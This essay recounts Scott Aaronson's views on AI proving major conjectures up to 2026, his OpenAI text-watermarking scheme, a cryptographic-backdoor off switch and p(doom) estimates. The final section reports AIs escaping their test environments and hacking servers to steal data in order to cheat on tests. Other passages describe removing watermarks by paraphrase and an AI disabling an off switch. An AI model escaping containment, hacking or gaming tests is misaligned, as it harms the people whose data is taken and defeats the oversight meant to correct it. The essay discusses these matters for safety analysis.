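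Aaronson recounted in *The QMA Singularity* (2025) that GPT-5's first answer was confident and wrong. He explained the error, and after a few more exchanges, all within half an hour, it suggested the sum. He thought that he and Witteveen would have managed without it in a week or two. Other theorists commented that the trick was standard in nearby fields, and Aaronson agreed that it should have been obvious. A reader, Phillip Harris, then suggested multiplying the terms (1 − λ) instead, which looked simpler and seemed to solve one of the paper's open problems. The episode showed that GPT-5 could be a well-read assistant, though not yet an original mathematician. But models had done much worse on similar problems a year earlier.

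In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture on the unit distance problem, apparently in one attempt. Aaronson gave several reasons for caution in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*. People heard less about the hundreds of problems the model had failed to solve, mathematicians had mostly been trying to prove Erdős right, and few specialists in the area knew the algebraic number theory that the counterexample required. AI might therefore be finding results that people could have found but happened to miss, at least "right now".

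Aaronson was impatient with commenters who judged AI only by its latest result. He said they should remember where it had been four years earlier and at least try to draw a straight line through the data. In 2008 he had criticised Kurzweil for trusting such lines too far, but now he thought Kurzweil and Yudkowsky could be forgiven for asking whether people would listen to them now.

By August, OpenAI had announced solutions to ten more open problems. In *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, Aaronson wrote that this was "pretty clearly the last year" of research in mathematics and theoretical computer science in the style he had known. Two readers replied that the result that excited him most, about the difficulty of computing a quantity called the permanent, only applied classical techniques. He asked why the problem had then been stuck for decades. The readers had a point about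 originality, but a machine that applies old techniques where experts have neglected to would still change how people do research.

He elaborated in September, after AI and human mathematicians had solved a version of the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the seven million-dollar Millennium Problems. He expected to prove theorems from then on only for enjoyment or understanding, not because anyone needed him to. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), he recalled that twenty years earlier even sceptical computer scientists would have agreed on the warning signs, which included AI agents breaking out of containment and AI solving Millennium Problems. Both had now happened. He described his position as the sceptical one of 2006, updated with the evidence, and said that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge of their lifetimes.

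He also wrote that the singularity had already started, though it was "wildly unevenly distributed". In 2008 he had used the word to talk about overcoming death and misery, which had still not happened. He now meant the start of a process that would reshape everyone's life, which is closer to Kurzweil's definition.

OpenAI released 372 more results on 6 October, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Aaronson listed over a dozen in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) and thought any one of them could have been the result of the year in its area. Several answered questions that he had posed or cared about for decades. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had long worked on the conjecture, could not read the paper without AI help but said it introduced a completely new kind of code. That made it much harder to argue that AI only found standard tricks in other people's papers.

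### His own conjecture and the Riemann Hypothesis

The next proof to affect Aaronson directly came in November from a startup, Physical Superintelligence, which used an internal version of Anthropic's model Claude. The proof settled a conjecture that he and Andris Ambainis had made in 2009. They wanted to know how much a quantum computer can gain when it answers a yes-or-no question about a long string of random bits, if the only thing counted is how often it looks at the string.

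If a quantum algorithm looks at the bits T times, its probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial in those bits of degree at most 2T. Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that every such polynomial, unless it is nearly constant, depends noticeably on at least one bit. If they are right, an ordinary computer could work out which bit that is, read it, and repeat this with the remaining bits. Eventually no unread bit would matter much, so the computer could predict what the quantum algorithm would probably answer. It might need many more looks than the quantum algorithm, but the number would grow only as a fixed power of T, not exponentially.

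Aaronson had expected this answer. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), he explained that it does not affect the best-known quantum speedups, including the one for factoring numbers, because they do not concern yes-or-no questions about random data. He was satisfied to have been right but disappointed that people had not proved it first, as he thought they very likely would have, given some more years. Human experts had already understood the proof and written an exposition of it.

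On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The original hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Primes become rarer among larger numbers, and near a number x, about one in ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Aaronson explained the hypothesis by imagining that each number has that chance of being prime, independently of the others. The expected number of primes up to a million would then be about 78,627, and the actual number is 78,498, a difference of 129. According to the hypothesis, the difference never grows much beyond the square root of the upper limit, which is 1,000 for a limit of a million. Computers had confirmed the pattern up to very large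 numbers, but only a proof could show that it always holds.

The proof is 17.4 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks formal proofs step by step. Aaronson bet that the proof would turn out to be correct. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct after several independent programs had checked it. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP.

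### The marker and the unguessable distance

In a comment on *The Singularity Is Far*, Aaronson gave "being able to prove the Riemann Hypothesis in 1 second or less" as one way to recognise greater-than-human intelligence. William Newman objected that this bar was much higher than necessary, because machines only ten or a hundred times better than people at designing AI would already make things very strange.

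No machine has literally met the marker, because the proof took far longer than a second. Alpöge said that he and Claude worked on it for months, that he steered them towards combining two ideas from a simpler setting, and that Claude far outpaced him near the end. Even checking the finished proof took one independent checker nearly 28 minutes, according to the log that Sutherland (2026) published in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. But mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis for 167 years, so the time limit now looks like the least important part of the marker, as Newman had said. Aaronson had already relaxed the limit in May, when he wrote of soon sharing the earth with entities that could prove the hypothesis and solve quantum gravity "after 30 seconds of thought".

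The proof is also a good test of his claim that nobody can judge how far away a great theorem is. On 10 August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that Claude had attempted the Riemann Hypothesis and failed, though it made progress on a related problem. Scientific American wrote in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". The proof appeared just over three months later. Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), noted that only a week before the proof, forecasters still expected it in 2035.

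One strong hint had come in the autumn, when AI proved a weaker version of the hypothesis. The evening before the announcement, a dinner companion asked Aaronson whether the full proof was still several years off, and he answered that nobody should be sure of such things any more. His 2008 premise that nobody can see how far off the singularity is has therefore held up well. His mistake was to conclude from it that the singularity was probably very far off.

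These theorems are weaker evidence about human-level AI in general. A computer can check a proof, so a model can try many approaches and learn which ones succeed, but much human work has no such test. One commenter made this point in May, adding that the hard part of programming is often deciding what the program should do. Yudkowsky accepted the distinction but was not much reassured, because he expected the methods to carry over to anything that people can definitely test, including making better AI. Aaronson hoped that the singularity would be confined to "our little corner of the world", where people work on hard mathematical problems.

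Aaronson will now guess even about P versus NP, which he had left alone in 2008 because easier questions had to come first. One of these was VP versus VNP, which researchers had treated as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s. After the proofs appeared, he wrote in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that his confidence in P ≠ NP had risen from 95 to 96 per cent, and that he had no idea whether a proof would take a day or a year. The next day, OpenAI's proof of a limit on how fast anyone can multiply matrices changed his mind again, because he had never expected proving such a limit to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), he said that for the first time he felt "in my bones" that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off.

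Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, made a similar mistake but drew a more cautious lesson from it. In 2022 he wrote that AI was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs, and he did not imagine that within five years it would be finding the proofs itself. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), written before the November proofs, he said he had given up predicting what AI would prove next, but still predicted that P versus NP would need new techniques that AI would not come up with on its own.

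## His work at OpenAI and his view of the danger

In June 2022 Aaronson announced that he was taking a year's leave from the University of Texas at Austin to work at OpenAI. His task was to find out what theoretical computer science could offer AI safety. He wrote in *OpenAI!* that he didn't yet know what, if anything, computational complexity could contribute to getting an AI to do what people want.

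Aaronson got the job through his blog. Readers had asked what it would take for him to work on AI safety, and he said he would need a technical question, even a small one, that he might be able to answer. Jan Leike of OpenAI saw this and wrote to ask whether he was serious. OpenAI's staff already had a use for complexity theory in mind. Its theorems on interactive proofs show how a weak verifier can check the claims of a much more powerful prover by questioning it, and people overseeing a superhuman AI would be in the verifier's position. But the method requires a mathematical statement of what the verifier is checking, and nobody has one for "the AI being nice to humans".

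In 2008 Aaronson had doubted that anyone could usefully prepare for a machine they knew nothing about. He now thought researchers could run experiments on systems such as GPT-3 and discover their own mistakes. He admitted that he had kept his distance from the subject until it was respectable. His reason was that he could think of almost no research programme that had succeeded over decades against the scientific mainstream. He allowed that this reasoning might be self-serving, and it also works only if somebody else is willing to start earlier.

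Aaronson's year at OpenAI was extended to two. In their weekly calls, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, would encourage Aaronson's projects and then ask him for the mathematical definition of goodness, but Aaronson spent most of his effort on a smaller problem.

### How the watermark works

His main project was a watermark, a hidden statistical signal in a model's text that lets someone with the secret key detect that the model wrote it. Aaronson explained in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, a November 2022 talk, that most misuses of GPT he could think of required concealing its involvement. For example, students would hand in its essays as their own, and propagandists would flood blogs with its comments. A reliable watermark would make nearly all of these misuses harder.

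OpenAI could instead have stored everything its models wrote, but answering queries about those records might reveal what other customers had been writing. Another option was to train a classifier to recognise machine-written prose. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023), Aaronson said that such classifiers had attributed parts of the Bible to machines, and he expected any given classifier to become less accurate as models came closer to human writing.

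A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. It gives every possible next token a probability, and the company's server normally draws one at random. Aaronson left the probabilities alone and replaced the random draw:

1. A function with a secret key takes the last few tokens together with each candidate i, and returns a number rᵢ between 0 and 1. The same input always gives the same number, but without the key the numbers look random.
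2. The server raises each rᵢ to the power 1/pᵢ, where pᵢ is the candidate's probability.
3. It picks the candidate with the largest result.

Suppose that after "The night was" the model gives "dark" a probability of 0.8 and "cold" a probability of 0.2:

| Candidate | Probability p | Number r | Power 1/p | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dark | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.42 |
| cold | 0.2 | 0.9 | 5 | 0.59 |

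The server writes "cold". An unlikely word faces a high power, so it wins only when its number is close to 1.

Over many random numbers, each word is still chosen as often as the model's probabilities require. In this example, "dark" is chosen whenever its number is larger than the fourth power of the number for "cold". The fourth power of a random number between 0 and 1 averages one-fifth, so "dark" is chosen four times in five, matching the model's probability of 0.8. The same calculation works for any number of candidates. Aaronson told AXRP that this result had surprised people, who expected a watermark to make the writing worse.

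He gave the full rule in that interview. His lecture covers only the case where the tokens are equally probable. The exponent is then the same for every token, so the server simply takes the one with the largest number. *Token-Level Attribution of Multi-Mode LLM Watermarks* (2026) instead uses the largest log(r)/p, which picks the same token because it is the logarithm of the same score. The paper adds that the probabilities are exactly right only where the preceding few tokens have not occurred before, since a repeated phrase produces the same numbers again.

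The detector needs the key and the text, but not the prompt or the model's probabilities. It recomputes r for each token and adds up log(1/(1 − r)), which is about 0.7 when r is 0.5, 2.3 when r is 0.9 and 4.6 when r is 0.99. People writing without the key choose their words independently of r, so their text averages exactly 1 per token. The watermark raises the average by favouring tokens with a high r. When two tokens are equally likely, for example, the server picks the one with the larger r, and the average rises to 1.5.

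A text of 400 such even choices would therefore score about 400 without the watermark, give or take 20, and about 600 with it. If only one token in ten is an even choice and the model is certain of the rest, the expected score with the watermark is only 420, which text without it could easily reach by chance. The detector would then need a hundred times as much text to detect the watermark as reliably as in the first case.

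Aaronson proved that the number of tokens needed to detect the watermark grows with the inverse square of the average entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the model's next token is, but only with the logarithm of the confidence required. A few hundred tokens of ordinary prose seemed to be enough, but a list of prime numbers can carry almost no watermark. *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking* (2026) keeps his method of choosing tokens but replaces his test with one that should in theory need less text. Rewording weakens the watermark, and a thorough paraphrase or a translation can remove it.

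Publishing the key would have let anyone check a text for the watermark, but it would also have let anyone forge the watermark to "prove" that OpenAI's model had written something vile. Aaronson wanted a scheme with separate keys for inserting and checking the watermark, but did not know how to make one.

### From prototype to legal requirement

Hendrik Kirchner, an engineer at OpenAI, built a working prototype of a watermark. In his lecture, Aaronson imagined that responsible companies would adopt a watermark if it proved cheap and harmless, much as search engines respect a website's request not to be indexed. OpenAI's leaders decided against using one. Aaronson (2026), in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, says this was mostly because they feared customers would dislike the idea and leave for a competitor that didn't use a watermark.

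They had some reason to worry. The Decoder's *OpenAI has a highly accurate ChatGPT text detector* (2024), summarising a Wall Street Journal investigation, reported that the tool had been ready for about a year and that nearly a third of ChatGPT users opposed it in an internal survey. But Willison (2024) quoted the Journal's account of a worldwide survey from April 2023, in which people favoured a detection tool by four to one. In an August 2024 update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), OpenAI said it had given priority to marking sound and images.

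If only one company watermarks its text, it risks losing customers to those that don't, so Aaronson hoped for a law requiring watermarks. California passed one but exempted text. The European Union's AI Act covers text, and on 14 August 2026 Anthropic announced in *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) that it would comply by watermarking future Claude models. It chose a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind already used in its Gemini models, and traced this family of methods to Aaronson's 2022 proposal. SynthID-Text picks tokens by a kind of knockout tournament instead of Aaronson's formula, but it also changes only the source of the randomness. When Google tested it on some Gemini users, they gave responses a thumbs up or down about as often as before.

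Aaronson was pleased to be credited, though he regretted never having published a paper on the scheme. By the time he started writing one, other researchers had already taken up the idea and moved past it. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the detector is in private preview, open to approved groups such as regulators, journalists, researchers and educational organisations, although Aaronson had understood from Anthropic's announcement that anyone would be able to check a text. When colleagues suspect their students of cheating, he mainly refers them to Pangram, which doesn't rely on watermarks and is the kind of detector he had expected to fall behind.

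OpenAI announced a text watermark of its own in October 2026. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, OpenAI still called the technology early and significantly limited. Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) quotes a report that the watermark, called textGrain, would go first to users in the European Union. At the 2022 lecture, a student had jokingly asked Aaronson to hold his tool back until May 2026, after graduation, and OpenAI's announcement came five months after that date.

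### A hidden off switch

A watermark helps against people who misuse AI, but not against an AI that has escaped human control. To guard against that danger, Aaronson proposed an off switch based on a 2022 result by Shafi Goldwasser and three other cryptographers. They had shown how to plant a backdoor in a simple neural network, so that a secret input makes the network behave as the person who planted it chose. Even someone who can read every parameter cannot find the backdoor without solving a problem that computer scientists believe is intractable.

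People usually object that a clever enough AI would disable an off switch. Aaronson answered that an AI unable to find the backdoor could be sure of removing it only by rebuilding itself from scratch, and might then lose abilities it wanted to keep. However, the cryptographers' proof covers only networks two layers deep, and the switch would be useful only if people recognised the danger while they could still deliver the secret input.

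The same result limits interpretability, the attempt to work out what a network is doing by examining its internals, because some of what is inside may be impossible to find. Aaronson was still enthusiastic about interpretability. He described an experiment by Burns, Ye, Klein and Steinhardt on language models that had picked up a pattern of false answers from their prompts and continued it. The researchers found that the models' inner layers still represented the true answer, but the later layers overrode it. Aaronson saw this as the beginnings of a lie detector for AI, though he cautioned that nobody knew why the method worked or whether it would generalise, and that the "truth" it found might only be whatever the training text treated as true.

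He also considered how to learn when a wrong question can be fatal, as in the game Minesweeper. Someone choosing how large a model to train has a similar problem, since a small model teaches little about the danger and a very large one might itself be dangerous. The obvious policy is to increase the size gradually, but he had no principled way to say how gradually. In the abstract of his November 2024 talk *AI Safety and Theoretical Computer Science*, Aaronson still listed watermarking first among theory's possible contributions and conceded that progress in AI safety had been almost entirely empirical.

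### Why he was not terrified

By 2022 Aaronson and Yudkowsky had switched positions. Yudkowsky had once urged people to drop everything and work on AI safety, but now thought it was too late and put the chance that AI would kill everyone above 99 per cent. Aaronson thought the research was just becoming fruitful. He complained that Yudkowsky answered every proposal by saying that the AI would be smarter than that. If that reply is valid, no precaution can work, so Aaronson suggested that researchers assume it isn't and prepare for a future in which AI improves gradually and people can learn from their mistakes.

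That is sensible advice about what to work on, but it doesn't show that the danger is small. Aaronson's separate reason for thinking it small was that he considered the gradual future more plausible, and expected to see an AI that tried to kill everyone and was "really inept at it" before one that could succeed.

He gave another reason in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), where he resisted the orthogonality thesis, the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. He argued that education had improved people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them, and had helped to end slavery and emancipate women. He granted that the world would have been better off if A. Q. Khan, who helped Pakistan build nuclear weapons, had never learned how. A commenter signing as AG under Aaronson's December 2023 retrospective thought this passed over some very large exceptions, since German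 universities had been among the best in the world until the Nazis took power.

Yudkowsky's case does not require an AI to be malicious. In a July 2023 discussion whose transcript Aaronson posted, Yudkowsky said that people were on course to build something smarter than humanity without being able to shape its preferences, and that if it didn't care about them either way, they would probably end up dead. This largely answers the argument from education. Education may widen people's sympathy, but they had some to begin with, and a machine could understand every argument for kindness without being moved.

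### What the 2 per cent meant

In December 2023, critics were mocking Aaronson for putting his p(doom), the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, at "merely" 2 per cent. He replied that the figure covered only the classic paperclip-maximiser scenario, in which a superintelligent AI is told to make as many paperclips as possible and converts the whole solar system, including people, into paperclips.

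He jokingly claimed to have used "a rigorous Bayesian methodology". His friends in the rationalist community would consider an estimate of about 50 per cent sane, and his other friends about 0.1 per cent. He took the geometric mean, roughly 2 per cent, so that both groups would sneer at him equally. An ordinary average would have been 25 per cent. As the joke implied, the estimate was based on his friends' opinions and not on the behaviour of AI. If the sceptical friends had said 0.01 per cent, it would have dropped to 0.7 per cent.

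He gave "a much higher probability" to an existential catastrophe in which AI plays some causal part. Nuclear war, pandemics and runaway climate change are possible without AI, but he expected AI to be involved soon in nearly everything people do, and so in whatever goes wrong. He declined to name a figure because he would first have had to define a "critical causal role". For example, Facebook played some part in Donald Trump's election in 2016, but it is hard to say whether that part was critical. He imagined commentators on humanity's last day arguing over whether a president, a dictator or an AI adviser had decided to launch the missiles.

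The distinction is reasonable, but a government deciding whether to slow AI down would need to know how much AI adds to the total risk. Neither probability quite measures that, and some of the catastrophes in the wider category would have happened without AI.

Aaronson also used 2 per cent in a different sense. A reader at Astral Codex Ten quoted him as saying that his "Faust parameter", the highest risk of an existential catastrophe he would accept, "might be as high as" 2 per cent. Someone could set that limit and still believe the real danger is far greater, in which case they would have to oppose going ahead.

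### Misuse and machines that break out

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's safety team, published a long essay called "Situational Awareness". He argued that AI would transform civilisation within five to ten years, and that the United States must reach superintelligence before China and stop others from stealing its models. In a post with the same title, Aaronson described the essay as one of the most extraordinary documents he had ever read, but did not vouch for its predictions.

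A commenter, jonathan, objected that nobody knew how to control a superintelligent AI, so a race with China was close to the worst possible plan. Aaronson agreed that Aschenbrenner had only weak answers, but he took the essay seriously because he thought AI might let bad people destroy the world decades before any AI could decide to do so itself. Jonathan replied that an AI powerful enough for that would already be beyond its owners' control, and that a few decades' delay was little comfort if everyone died at the end. Aaronson's view depends on a long period in which AI is powerful enough to be a decisive weapon but still under human control, and he gave no argument that there would be one.

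But Aaronson told another commenter that language models had surprised everyone so much that the burden of proof was now on doubters to show there was no appreciable chance of AI becoming very dangerous in the near future.

On 7 August 2026 Aaronson noted that several AIs had broken out of their testing environments and hacked into servers to steal data, as the rationalists had been ridiculed for predicting. He took some comfort that the AIs were trying to cheat on their tests rather than pursue strange goals of their own. Nobody had died, and no infrastructure had gone down. The incidents fit his 2022 expectation that limited failures would come before catastrophic ones. They fit less well with his emphasis on bad actors, since no one had told the AIs to break out. He hoped people would take this warning more seriously than they had taken many similar ones.
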